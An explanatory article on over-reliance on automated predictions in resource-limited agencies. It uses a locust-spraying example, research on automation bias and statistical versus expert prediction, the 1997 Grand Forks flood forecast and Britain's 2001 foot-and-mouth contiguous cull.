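# Over-reliance on automated predictions in pest control, disaster response and public agencies

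## Predictions, scarce resources and over-reliance

Over-reliance on automated predictions means following a model's output when other available evidence, or the model's known error rate, gives reason not to. It matters most in agencies that have too few crews, aircraft, inspectors or funds to act everywhere, such as those that fight pests, epidemics and floods, inspect restaurants or investigate reports of child abuse. These agencies increasingly use predictive models to decide where to act. Officials also make the opposite error of ignoring or overruling a correct prediction.

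Suppose a locust control officer has one spray aircraft and a map on which a model has marked forty probable infestations. The aircraft can treat perhaps five before the insects move on. An officer who simply sends it to the five sites the model rates most likely to be infested is treating three questions as one: where the locusts are, where spraying would prevent damage, and which sites should get the five flights when the others will go untreated. The model's developers trained it to answer only the first question.

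### Where the problem is and where action would help

Suppose that the model has its probabilities exactly right, and that four of the marks look like this (the figures are invented).

| Site | Chance that locusts are there | What the aircraft would meet | Crops saved if locusts are there | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | A swarm that will have flown on before the aircraft arrives | 0 hectares | 0 hectares |
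| B | 80% | A valley where fighting has closed the airspace | 0 hectares | 0 hectares |
| C | 70% | Adults that have already laid eggs in the soil, out of reach of the spray | 50 hectares | 35 hectares |
| D | 50% | Wingless young locusts next to a grain district | 400 hectares | 200 hectares |

An officer who works down the list by probability flies to A, then B, then C. The locusts at A have moved, the aircraft cannot reach those at B, and those at C would hardly respond to treatment. The best flight comes last, though not because of any error in the predictions.

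Most research on the general form of this mistake is about people rather than places. A case's baseline risk is its expected outcome if nobody intervenes, and its treatment effect is the difference that intervening would make. Agencies often rank cases by risk because they can estimate it from old administrative records, whereas estimating treatment effects well usually takes a randomized trial. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) explain that the average outcome under any targeting rule equals the average outcome with no treatment, plus the share of cases treated multiplied by the average effect among those treated. Two rules with the same budget therefore differ only in the average effect among the cases they treat. Risk is useful for targeting only to the extent that it is correlated with treatment effect.

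Sharma and Wilder checked how closely risk tracks benefit in data from five randomized trials: capital grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headache and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied a good deal in ways that risk did not explain. When the researchers could estimate treatment effects accurately, targeting by effect did substantially better than targeting by risk, even for a policymaker with a strong preference for helping the worst-off. But they got accurate estimates by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no agency can do, and most of the trials had not collected enough information to produce such estimates without it. Ranking by risk may often be the best an agency can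 do, which is a good reason to ask someone in the field about A, B and C before the aircraft leaves.

Sometimes a prediction is enough to decide what to do. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought with a person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the other person needs only a forecast, because umbrellas are already known to work in the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions are like the umbrella decision. Spraying locusts is partly like it, because the officer knows that the pesticide kills the insects it lands on, but doesn't know whether it will land on any.

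In schools and universities, prediction has not always led to clear benefits. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or null effects. The studies differ in method and setting, so comparing them cannot establish why the results differed, though one obvious difference is that the Georgia programme came with advisers. Liu and colleagues also point out that adding resources may serve an agency's goals better than reallocating the ones it has. In pest control, for example, a second aircraft might save more grain than a better map.

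### Base rates and precision

The probabilities in the table were assumed to be correct. Real models make mistakes, and how much the mistakes matter depends on how rare the problem is.

Suppose the map covers 1,000 squares of desert and 20 of them hold locusts. The base rate, meaning the share of all places that really have the problem, is 2%. The model marks 16 of the 20 infested squares and, by mistake, 24 of the 980 clean ones, which gives the officer's forty marks. Its precision, the share of marked places that really have the problem, is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Yet the same model has classified 97% of all squares correctly, a figure that would look splendid in a sales brochure. (A map with no marks at all would have scored 98%.)

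In a quiet season, when only 5 squares hold locusts, the same model finds 4 of the 5 and still marks about 24 clean squares. Precision falls to 4 out of 28, or 14%. An agency that bought the model because of its results in a bad year would waste most of its flights in a quiet one. A ground-truth check would reveal this. It is a direct observation that tests a prediction at a particular place, such as a field survey, a gauge reading or an excavation.

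A model can raise many alerts and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. Liu and colleagues cite an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In that test, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients but failed to identify 67% of those who had sepsis.

### Three roles for a model

How much harm such errors do depends on the model's role in the decision. Its prediction may be one piece of evidence, which the officer weighs together with scouts' reports, phone calls from herders and yesterday's wind. It may be a default, so the aircraft goes to the marked sites unless somebody overrides the model. Or it may be the only input, with nobody weighing other evidence.

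A prediction can become the sole input to a decision by rule or by habit. The clearest rule is a trigger, a threshold fixed in advance at which a model's output releases money or starts action. Habit is harder to see from outside because the model is still formally a default. An officer may have full authority to override the model's map but never do so, or the agency may have let its scouts go, leaving the officer with nothing to compare with the map.

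Administrative law in the United Kingdom forbids officials to "fetter" a discretion that statute gives them, for instance by applying a policy without considering the case at hand. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the public sector, concludes that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches that principle. But it also advises agencies to bar staff from interfering with a system that clearly outperforms them at a task, because interference can make the results worse. An agency can follow both pieces of advice only if it divides the work, leaving the calculation to the machine and the judgement that the law requires to the official. Using a prediction as the sole input is therefore over-reliance only when there was reason to look further.

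### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or make biased decisions. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

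Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley blame it largely on false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they set the balance between false alarms and missed cases. The quiet-season map is an example. An officer who has flown to six marks and found only sand will probably stop opening the map, and will then miss the four infestations it did show.

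Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, who are left with whatever tasks are not automated. A ministry that buys the map and dismisses its scouts has abused automation in this sense. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to hesitate before putting all the blame on the officer.

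Automation bias is a narrower term for the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Experimenters have observed it in flight simulators and among radiologists. It leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes a commission error by spraying a site marked on the map although a scout has reported it empty, and an omission error by leaving a swarm alone because the map doesn't mark it, even though a herder has reported it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. They liken the weak form to negligence and argue that in the strong form people hand over a judgement that was theirs to make.

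On their account, automation bias requires accessible contrary evidence, and they would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Over-reliance is a broader category. An officer with no scouts, no calls from herders and a map with 14% precision has no evidence against any particular mark, so flying to one need not show automation bias. Treating every mark as a certain infestation would still be over-reliance, because the map's error rate is reason enough for doubt.

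The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a prediction that is more accurate than one's own judgement, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. It is easier to allege than to show. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker, based on estimated treatment effects. The caseworkers largely ignored it. That was aversion only if the suggestions were better than the caseworkers' own choices, and a trial in which few people follow the suggestions can provide little evidence of whether they were.

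### Statistical rules and expert judgement

Anyone who wants to keep people involved in these decisions must address long-standing evidence that simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as trained experts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace this evidence to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons and found that the statistical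 method had equalled or surpassed the expert in every one.

The fullest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formal rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project, the rule did better by a worthwhile margin (roughly, correct in 60% of cases against 50%) in 64 of 136 studies, the two were about even in 64, and the expert did better in 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the rule used, and more. They did worse partly because people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues), a more recent study of judges' decisions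 to jail defendants, likewise concludes that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

An officer who overrules the map on a hunch will therefore probably do worse than the map. But the studies compared ways of combining facts that somebody had already gathered, so they don't support an agency's decision to stop gathering them. The successful rules also relied on human observers. One scale from 1941, which predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, combined 30 variables, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions. A formula can include a scout's report in the same way. The comparisons concerned patients, students, offenders and similar groups, so it is unclear how far the result applies to locusts or rivers.

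Grove and Meehl argue, correctly, that anyone who chooses an intervention is already predicting that it will change the odds. This is their answer to the complaint that practitioners want to change outcomes and not merely predict them. At sites A to D, the officer needs a prediction of what a flight would achieve, and even an accurate map of where locusts are likely to be does not provide that prediction.

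They also criticise people who say that they "use both" methods. If the formula favours a dental school applicant and the admissions committee does not, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. Similarly, an agency that calls its model one piece of evidence among several has not described a procedure until it decides what to do when the map conflicts with the scouts' findings.

Grove and Meehl's own guidance on that point rests on one of Meehl's examples. An equation gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl accept that the researcher should drop the equation's prediction, because anyone can verify the cast with near-perfect reliability and everyone agrees that it would keep him from going. The special circumstances that experts usually cite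 meet neither condition. If experts' overrides were right more often than not, they argue, experts would beat the formulas overall, and they do not. But they concede that many disagreements between expert and formula come from inconsistent weighing of ordinary facts, and that these could outweigh a smaller number of justified overrides. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They suggested that, if research did confirm this possibility, experts should still override the formula, but only past a high threshold.

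A scout's observation of bare sand at site A this morning comes close to meeting both conditions. It is slightly weaker evidence than a hip cast, because the scout may have missed something or a swarm may have landed by the afternoon. But it is a far better reason to divert the aircraft than an officer's feeling that the map looks wrong.

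## The 1997 Red River flood: one forecast number for the dikes of Grand Forks

In the spring of 1997, the cities of Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, which face each other across the Red River, had to decide how high to build their dikes. They had to use a forecast, since no one can observe a flood crest two months before it arrives. They worked from a single figure from the National Weather Service, the US agency that forecasts rivers, which predicted a crest of 49 feet on the local gauge. The river reached 54.35 feet. *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), a fact sheet from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, reports that floodwater damaged 83% of the homes in Grand Forks and that 90% of the city's 52,500 residents evacuated. The National Weather Service's survey of the disaster (1998) put the damage along the US part of the river at about $4 billion,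 including $3.6 billion in the two cities and their immediate surroundings. The survey attributed no deaths directly to the flood.

### How the Service arrived at 49 feet

The survey's methods chapter, the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, describes how forecasters produced the spring outlook. They started from their model's current estimate of the snow on the ground and ran the model 60 days ahead twice, assuming a normal spring warm-up each time. The run with no further rain or snow gave a crest of 47.5 feet at East Grand Forks, and the run with average precipitation for the rest of the season gave 49 feet. The forecasters did not run a case with above-average precipitation, so neither figure was an upper limit.

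The model calculates flow, the volume of water passing each second, but people building a dike need the height of the water. Forecasters convert flow to height with a rating curve, a graph of height against flow that the US Geological Survey draws from measurements at the gauge. The curve stopped at the highest flow measured there. For a record flood, the forecasting software extended the curve along the same slope.

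That continuation caused most of the error in the last week's forecasts. The National Weather Service's *Hydraulic Analysis in the Grand Forks Vicinity* examines the forecast of 16 April, which gave a crest of 50 to 50.5 feet. The forecasters expected a flow of about 110,000 cubic feet per second at the crest, close to the actual 114,000, but their forecast height was 3.8 feet too low. The analysis attributes about 2 feet of this error to the flatness of the river, which makes the water stand higher when a flood is receding than at the same flow when it is rising. The cities' bridges accounted for 0.8 foot and the error in flow for 0.4 foot, while 0.6 foot remained unexplained. USGS's *Red River at Grand Forks, ND (05082500) Water-Level History* shows the effect of the flatness. The flow peaked on 18 April, when the river stood at 52.04 feet, but the river reached its greatest height four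 days later.

The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal flood defences, already had a different rating curve for Grand Forks, drawn up for a project it never built. The curve gave 54 feet for a flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second, almost exactly what happened. But the National Weather Service found that it gave 57 feet for the peak flow of 137,000, when the river actually stood at 52. A forecaster with both curves could not have known which to trust. It would still have been useful to know that they differed by 3.5 feet at the expected flow, which was more than the safety margin on the dikes.

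### From the outlook to the crest

According to its dated log, the National Weather Service warned on 13 February of a "severe" flood, meaning one at or above the previous record. The Corps then asked for numbers, and on 27 February the Service published the figures of 47.5 and 49 feet. The Corps used them to obtain $8 million for early flood-fighting. Officials decided to release this money, unlike in later schemes where a forecast releases money automatically.

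Official sources agree closely on the height of the dikes. FEMA gives 52 feet, the 49-foot forecast plus 3 feet of freeboard, the margin that engineers add above the expected water level. *Flooding in the Grand Forks-East Grand Forks North Dakota and Minnesota Area* (LeFever, Bluemle and Waldkirch, 1999), a history of flooding in the two cities, also gives 52 feet. The hydraulic analysis puts the tops of the levees, with sandbags, at 831.6 feet above sea level, equivalent to 52.6 feet on the gauge.

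On 5 and 6 April a blizzard dropped one to three inches of precipitation on the basin. The storm cut communications, and the Service needed about a week to estimate how much water it had added. The log continues as follows.

| Date | River level (feet) | Crest the Service expected (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 35.7 | 49.0 |
| 14 April | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| 16 April, evening | 48.8 | 50.0 to 50.5 |
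| 17 April, midday | 49.6 | 50.0 to 50.5 |
| 17 April, evening | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52.0 |
| 18 April, morning | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| 18 April, evening | 52.6 | near 54.0 |

The forecasters raised their figures because they were realising that the rating curve was wrong, not because they expected more water. They had some warning on 12 April, when flow measurements showed the river 3.55 feet higher than the curve implied, which the log attributes to ice. By 16 April the gap had narrowed to 0.94 foot, so anyone following the measurements had some reason to trust the curve again just before it went badly wrong.

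The small steps also did harm by encouraging crews to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, the survey's chapter on how people received the forecasts. By the time it was clear that this would not be enough, it was too late to move people and materials to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The Corps looked further ahead, and on the morning of 16 April its field staff received an alert to raise the levees to 54 feet, four feet above the crest then forecast. The dikes began to fail two days later, on 18 April, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet.

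### Reading 49 feet as a maximum

Many of the people the survey team interviewed had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest levels the river might reach. The political scientist Roger Pielke also interviewed decision makers in the basin in May 1997. *Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) examined who was responsible for what in the flood, and the online textbook *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, reproduces part of his analysis. Some officials believed in the range, some treated 49 feet as a ceiling, and some expected exactly 49 feet. Others allowed for an error of anywhere from 1 to 6 feet. On 8 April the *Grand Forks Herald* told its readers that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

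The outlook did not quantify its uncertainty, so readers could not easily tell which interpretation was right. The National Weather Service reported after the flood that it had issued 12 such outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997, and that the river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in 6 of those years. This record did not support reading 49 feet as a maximum.

Pielke describes the community's thinking as "anchored" to 49 feet. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number already in mind, even when new evidence calls for a larger change. Repetition seems to have strengthened it. According to the log, the Service stated or reaffirmed the figure 14 times between 27 February and 13 April. At first, 49 feet was the crest to expect if precipitation was average from then on. The blizzard brought more than that in two days, so on 6 April the Service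 dropped the condition but kept the number. The survey team found that users had expected the figure to rise straight after the storm. When it didn't, many took this as a sign of the Service's confidence, although the forecasters were still waiting for data.

The forecasters may have been anchored to the 49-foot figure too. On 3 April their model indicated a crest well below 49 feet, but the National Weather Service recorded that they were reluctant to lower the forecast. Overriding the model moved the forecast in the right direction, though no one could have foreseen the size of the blizzard two days later. Anchoring is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution here, because a careful forecaster would also have hesitated to lower the forecast with so much snow on the ground.

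Residents also judged the forecast against floods they remembered. The cities had survived a crest of 48.8 feet in 1979 and had held back another high river in 1996 without damage. A forecast only 0.2 foot above the 1979 crest therefore reassured people, and many felt ready for it. Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources lists an older record of 50.02 feet from 1897, but hardly anyone in 1997 could have remembered that flood. Most residents had no competing evidence available, so this was over-reliance rather than automation bias.

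MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) describes how residents felt about the number afterwards. Somebody had sprayed "49 feet my A--" on the wall of a ruined house.

### A rough chance of water above the dikes

In March 1997, an engineer could have roughly estimated the chance that the river would rise above 52 feet, starting from two pieces of information. The higher outlook figure was roughly a median, so the river was about as likely to peak above 49 feet as below it. According to Oceanography in the 21st Century, past predictions suggested an uncertainty of about 10%, which is 4.9 feet either way.

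Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve centred on 49 feet. The answer then depends on what "about 10%" means.

| If 4.9 feet is | Chance of exceeding 52 feet | Chance of exceeding 52.6 feet |
|---|---|---|
| the average size of a miss | 31% | 28% |
| one standard deviation (about two-thirds of crests fall within it) | 27% | 23% |
| a limit that only 1 crest in 20 falls outside | 12% | 7% |

The dikes had roughly a one-in-four chance of being too low, and conceivably as little as one in ten. This estimate assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, that they are proportionally no larger in a record flood than in an ordinary one, and that a dike holds until water reaches its top. The second assumption is doubtful because nobody had measured the river at such flows. The third is too optimistic, since the dikes began to give way at 51.6 feet. Twelve outlooks are also a small sample,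 and six successes in twelve are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Even so, the estimate could have changed decisions. A 12% chance of losing $3.6 billion is an expected loss of more than $400 million. Nobody knew the damage figure in advance, and it is uncertain whether the cities could have built another three feet of dike in time, or whether it would have held. But some precautions, such as moving records out of a basement, would have cost very little. Pawley (1999), in *The Red River Flood Of 1997*, a thesis on the government agencies involved, wanted to compare how the city had handled earlier floods but could not, because the emergency operations centre had kept those records in the basement of the police building, where the flood destroyed them.

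### Who should allow for the error

Oceanography in the 21st Century lists Pielke's conclusions, which include that the Service should find out how uncertain its outlooks are and learn to communicate that uncertainty. He also concludes that local officials should make the decisions about fighting the flood, and that the Service should not put itself in the position of determining how much risk a community faces. In 1997 neither side seems to have chosen the level of risk deliberately. The Service issued a number without a margin of error, the builders added three feet, and the result was a risk of perhaps one in four. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, apply methods from medical and business ethics to the same case. They also raise the question of who is responsible for the use of a forecast, along with the trade-off between people's desire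 for certainty and the risk of missing an event.

Pielke also wants local decision makers to become more "forecast-independent", so that less depends on whether a prediction is right. The obvious way is to keep houses off land that floods. Another, which LeFever and colleagues suggest, is to plan by water level, using maps that show which streets flood at each river height, however likely that height is. A city already on the riverbank can do little about its location in March, but it can use the maps.

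He also argues that misusing a prediction can do more harm than having none. The Grand Forks case does not clearly support this. If the city had had no forecast and had built its dikes three feet above the 1979 flood, they would have reached 51.8 feet. The outlook therefore added almost nothing to the height of the dikes, but it did bring money and attention weeks earlier. It may also have removed the unease that people would otherwise have felt about a winter with record snow.

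The National Weather Service issued 163 forecasts of above-record levels for the Red River and its tributaries that spring. Its official survey rated their overall quality as excellent, with difficulties at only three places. At two of these, Drayton and Pembina, the forecasts were too high. The crest came within 1 to 2 feet of the spring outlook everywhere except East Grand Forks, and the survey team thought the river would generally not have exceeded the outlook figures without the April blizzard. The Service was assessing its own work, but the record of crests largely supports its conclusions. However, the one bad miss, at East Grand Forks, accounted for 90% of the damage.

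The outlook for Fargo, upstream, was also just above the old record, at about 37.5 feet. Pawley reports a crest of 39.72 feet, so the forecast was 2.2 feet too low, an error slightly larger than the survey's range allows. A three-foot margin covers that error but not the 5.35-foot error at Grand Forks. The same method had given both cities too low a number that spring, and neither could have known which would have the larger error, so the outcome doesn't show that Fargo had better judgement.

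In March 2009 the Service forecast a 50% chance that the Red River would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo, as MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported. The forecast surprised the city administrator, Pat Zavoral, because the snow held about half as much water as in 1997. That gave him a plausible reason to dismiss it, but a wet autumn had left the soil saturated, and he said the city had to prepare as well as it could.

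Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus* ("Let the forewarned beware"), blames both forecasters and officials for the Grand Forks disaster. He argues that they planned for what they thought most likely and neglected the worst case. He calls this "probability-thinking" and recommends "possibility-thinking". The diagnosis is convincing, but the label is a little misleading, since a full set of probabilities would have included a 54-foot crest. A worst case alone also can't determine how high a dike should be. Early Canadian records suggest that some floods before 1882 were several feet higher than the 1997 flood, and a city would still have to consider how likely such a flood was before paying to keep it out.

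### River forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In spring 1997 the same forecast centre issued a probabilistic outlook for the Des Moines river basin in Iowa, but it had not yet adapted the method to the Red River. The survey team recommended using the method nationwide. The team also asked users what kind of forecast they wanted, and the National Weather Service reported that they disagreed. Some wanted a single best estimate, others wanted a range or a full set of probabilities, and some said they would like a range but would use only the highest number in it.

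Outlooks for the Red River now give the chances of different crest heights. The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2026), issued in January, gave the river at Grand Forks a 50% chance of exceeding 32.6 feet, a 10% chance of exceeding 42 feet and a 5% chance of exceeding 44.1 feet. Forecasters started the model from current river, snow and soil conditions, ran it through the weather of about 70 past years and ranked the resulting crests. An official can choose a level of risk and read off the height to prepare for. Under the old system, the official would have received a single number close to the 50% figure and had to guess how much higher the river might rise.

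Some of the old difficulties remain. The National Weather Service also summarises the probabilities in words, and in its 2026 outlook "low risk" means any chance below 35%. By that definition, a one-in-four chance of water above the dikes would have counted as low. The public may hear only the words, as in KAXE's headline *Low risk for significant spring flooding along the Red River* (2025). The Service says it produces the range of crests by varying the weather, so the range would not by itself capture an error in the rating curve, which caused much of the trouble in 1997. The Service does warn that the river may rise above the 5% level.

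More information about uncertainty may also change flood managers' decisions less than researchers hope. In interviews summarised by the water management blog Water Diplomacy, managers told researchers that they consider scientific evidence but must also work within regulations, institutional rules and limited resources. Morss (2010) therefore studies decisions together with forecasts in *Interactions among flood predictions, decisions, and outcomes*, comparing Grand Forks with floods in Colorado and California.

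The probabilities apply to the long-range outlook. Once the river is rising, the Service issues forecasts for the next seven days, which, according to the 2026 outlook, still give one expected level for each time. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, examined past floods and found that the Service's daily forecasts could be off by several feet and tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times. The crews on the dikes between 14 and 18 April 1997 were working from forecasts that gave a single level.

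## Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic: culling by a modelled rule

In late March 2001, the British government turned mathematical modellers' advice into a rule for controlling foot-and-mouth disease. Whenever vets confirmed the disease on a farm, slaughter teams had 48 hours to kill the susceptible animals on every farm that shared a boundary with it, whether or not those animals seemed ill. Vets and modellers argued for years about whether this policy, known as the contiguous cull, had shortened the epidemic.

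Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cloven-hoofed animals such as cattle, sheep and pigs. It causes fever and blisters, and countries that have it lose much of their export trade in livestock and meat. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) reports that the virus infected more than 2,000 British farms and other premises between February and September 2001. It estimates that the outbreak cost the public sector over £3 billion and the private sector over £5 billion.

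### Stamping out

Britain's traditional method of controlling foot-and-mouth, called stamping out, depends on speed and on vets' judgement. Vets find an infected farm and slaughter all its susceptible animals. They then trace the animals, people and vehicles that have been in contact with it, and slaughter the stock on any other farm they believe was exposed, which they call a dangerous contact. Meanwhile the government restricts livestock movements. Vets also inspect neighbouring farms, but slaughter the animals there only if they have a particular reason to think the virus has reached them.

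Efforts to control the 2001 epidemic started late. *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic*, a 2004 conference paper by Mansley, a government vet, traces the outbreak to pigs in Northumberland that had access to unprocessed waste food. The pigs had been ill since at least 12 February, a week before a vet noticed the disease at an abattoir in Essex. By then infected sheep from a nearby farm had passed through two busy markets, and Mansley estimates that they and the sheep they mixed with carried the virus to as many as 79 premises. The agriculture ministry's contingency plan had assumed no more than ten infected premises at a time. On 23 February the government banned livestock movements nationwide, which Mansley considers pivotal in limiting the epidemic.

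The ministry then ran short of vets. It had just over 300 in late February, and by mid-March they had to examine animals on up to ten farms a day. Slaughter fell behind, which gave infected animals more time to spread the virus. Daily averages calculated from the National Audit Office's running totals show how quickly confirmed cases were increasing.

| Period in 2001 | Newly confirmed premises per day |
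|---|---|
| 1 to 7 March | 11 |
| 7 to 14 March | 17 |
| 14 to 19 March | 27 |
| 19 to 25 March | 42 |

### The contiguous cull

On 15 March the government approved the slaughter of sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms in parts of Cumbria and south-west Scotland. Six days later a group of modellers met and concluded that the epidemic was out of control. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) reports that they expected thousands more cases and a peak that might not come until early May. They advised killing the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on adjoining farms within 48 hours. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, announced the policy on 23 March.

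The argument for killing apparently healthy animals was that some neighbours of an infected farm would already have the virus, and vets cannot see an infection in its first days. Culling an uninfected farm also leaves one fewer farm for the virus to infect. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, note that killing uninfected stock was never an explicit aim of the policy, but they think it explains much of the policy's benefit in their simulations.

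Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, report that culling covered 3,619 contiguous premises, 1,423 dangerous contacts, 2,980 farms in the 3-kilometre sheep cull and 280 in other local culls. Vets diagnosed the disease on 2,026 premises, fewer than one in five of those that lost animals to disease control.

Published totals for the animals killed differ mainly because they cover different groups of animals. The 2008 paper gives a total of 4.2 million slaughtered to control the disease, made up of about 3.5 million sheep, 592,000 cattle and 143,000 pigs. Farmers sent another 2.3 million to slaughter under a welfare scheme because the movement ban kept them from moving the animals to pasture or selling them. The combined total of about 6.5 million agrees with the National Audit Office's "more than six million".

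Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the deaths from the epidemic and its control at about ten million. The official total is lower, probably in large part because it leaves out many lambs and calves that died with their mothers that spring. Neither total is for the contiguous cull alone. Kahn's figure of nearly six million deaths from that cull must be far too high, because it includes the welfare scheme. Contiguous farms and dangerous contacts together accounted for less than half of the sheep and cattle killed for disease control.

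### Three models of spread between farms

King's advisory group included four teams of modellers. Imperial College London's model had the most influence on the 24- and 48-hour targets, according to Donaldson (2016), in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*. Donaldson sat on the group and at the time ran the Pirbright Laboratory, which diagnosed the disease. He writes that the Imperial model ignored which species a farm kept, and assumed that the virus infected a whole herd at once and that the animals then shed virus at the maximum rate until slaughter.

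Mansley reports that a pig can breathe out up to 3,000 times as much foot-and-mouth virus a day as other livestock. But it may take 6,000 infectious units to infect a pig through the air, compared with as few as 10 for a cow or a sheep. A model that ignores species differences will therefore overstate the danger from some farms and understate it from others. On the evening of 21 March, Roy Anderson of the Imperial team told BBC television that the infection would not peak "for many weeks to come".

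The second model came from a team that included Matt Keeling, later at the University of Warwick, and it did distinguish between species. Its inputs were the location and area of each farm and the number of animals it kept, taken largely from the agricultural census. In each simulation, an infected farm passes the virus to a healthy one at a rate that is the product of three numbers:

rate = susceptibility of the healthy farm × infectiousness of the infected farm × distance factor

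In the model, an uninfected farm's susceptibility and an infected farm's infectiousness depend on how many cattle and sheep each has. The distance factor shrinks as the farms get further apart, and the modellers estimated it from vets' tracing of contacts. Chance decides whether a farm catches the virus in each run, so the modellers repeated the simulation many times and looked at the range of results.

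Tildesley and colleagues published values for the model in 2008. For Cumbria, the model raises the number of cattle on a farm to the power 0.41 and the number of sheep to the power 0.20, then multiplies the cattle figure by 5.7. A farm with 100 cattle then has a susceptibility of 37.7, and one with 100 sheep has 2.5. At the same distance from the same infected farm, the cattle farm catches the virus at 15 times the rate. Quadrupling the herd to 400 multiplies its susceptibility by only 1.8. The version used in 2001 did not apply these powers, so quadrupling the herd would have quadrupled its susceptibility.

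InterSpread, the third model, also simulated how infection spread from farm to farm, based on chance and location. According to *Challenges to the Application of Spatially Explicit Stochastic Simulation Models*, a systematic review, modellers used it during the epidemic to compare control strategies. A revised version, InterSpread Plus, later helped New Zealand prepare for an outbreak.

### The critics' case

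Kitching and colleagues describe the cull as a policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models". Ministers acted on the models before anyone had shown that the models' predictions were accurate. In *Destructive tension* (2011), Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues add that the models used data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate livestock numbers, and they regard the models' assumptions about when infected herds give off virus, and how much, as highly improbable.

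Their most important claim is that stamping out and the movement ban had brought the spread of infection under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. Confirmed cases peaked on 27 March, but infections must have peaked earlier because animals take some days to show signs. Mansley allows five days for this, which he considers conservative, and dates the peak in infections to 22 March nationally and 17 March in Devon and in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland. Donaldson dates the national peak to 21 March. Sources date the start of the contiguous cull to 26, 27 or 29 March, so it began between four and eight days after the national peak in infections.

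The critics are probably right about this, which means the contiguous cull did not turn the epidemic round. It also counts heavily against Anderson's forecast of 21 March, because infections were at or near their peak that day. Nobody could have known this at the time, because confirmed cases were still climbing steeply and most animals infected that week had yet to show signs.

But an epidemic can be under control, meaning that each infected farm infects fewer than one other on average, and still cause many more cases. If 300 farms are infected at the peak and each infected farm infects 0.9 others on average, the total number of later cases is 300 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 2,700. If extra culling lowers the average to 0.7, the total is 700. These numbers are invented, but they show why the critics' dates don't rule out that the cull prevented many infections, even if it started after the peak.

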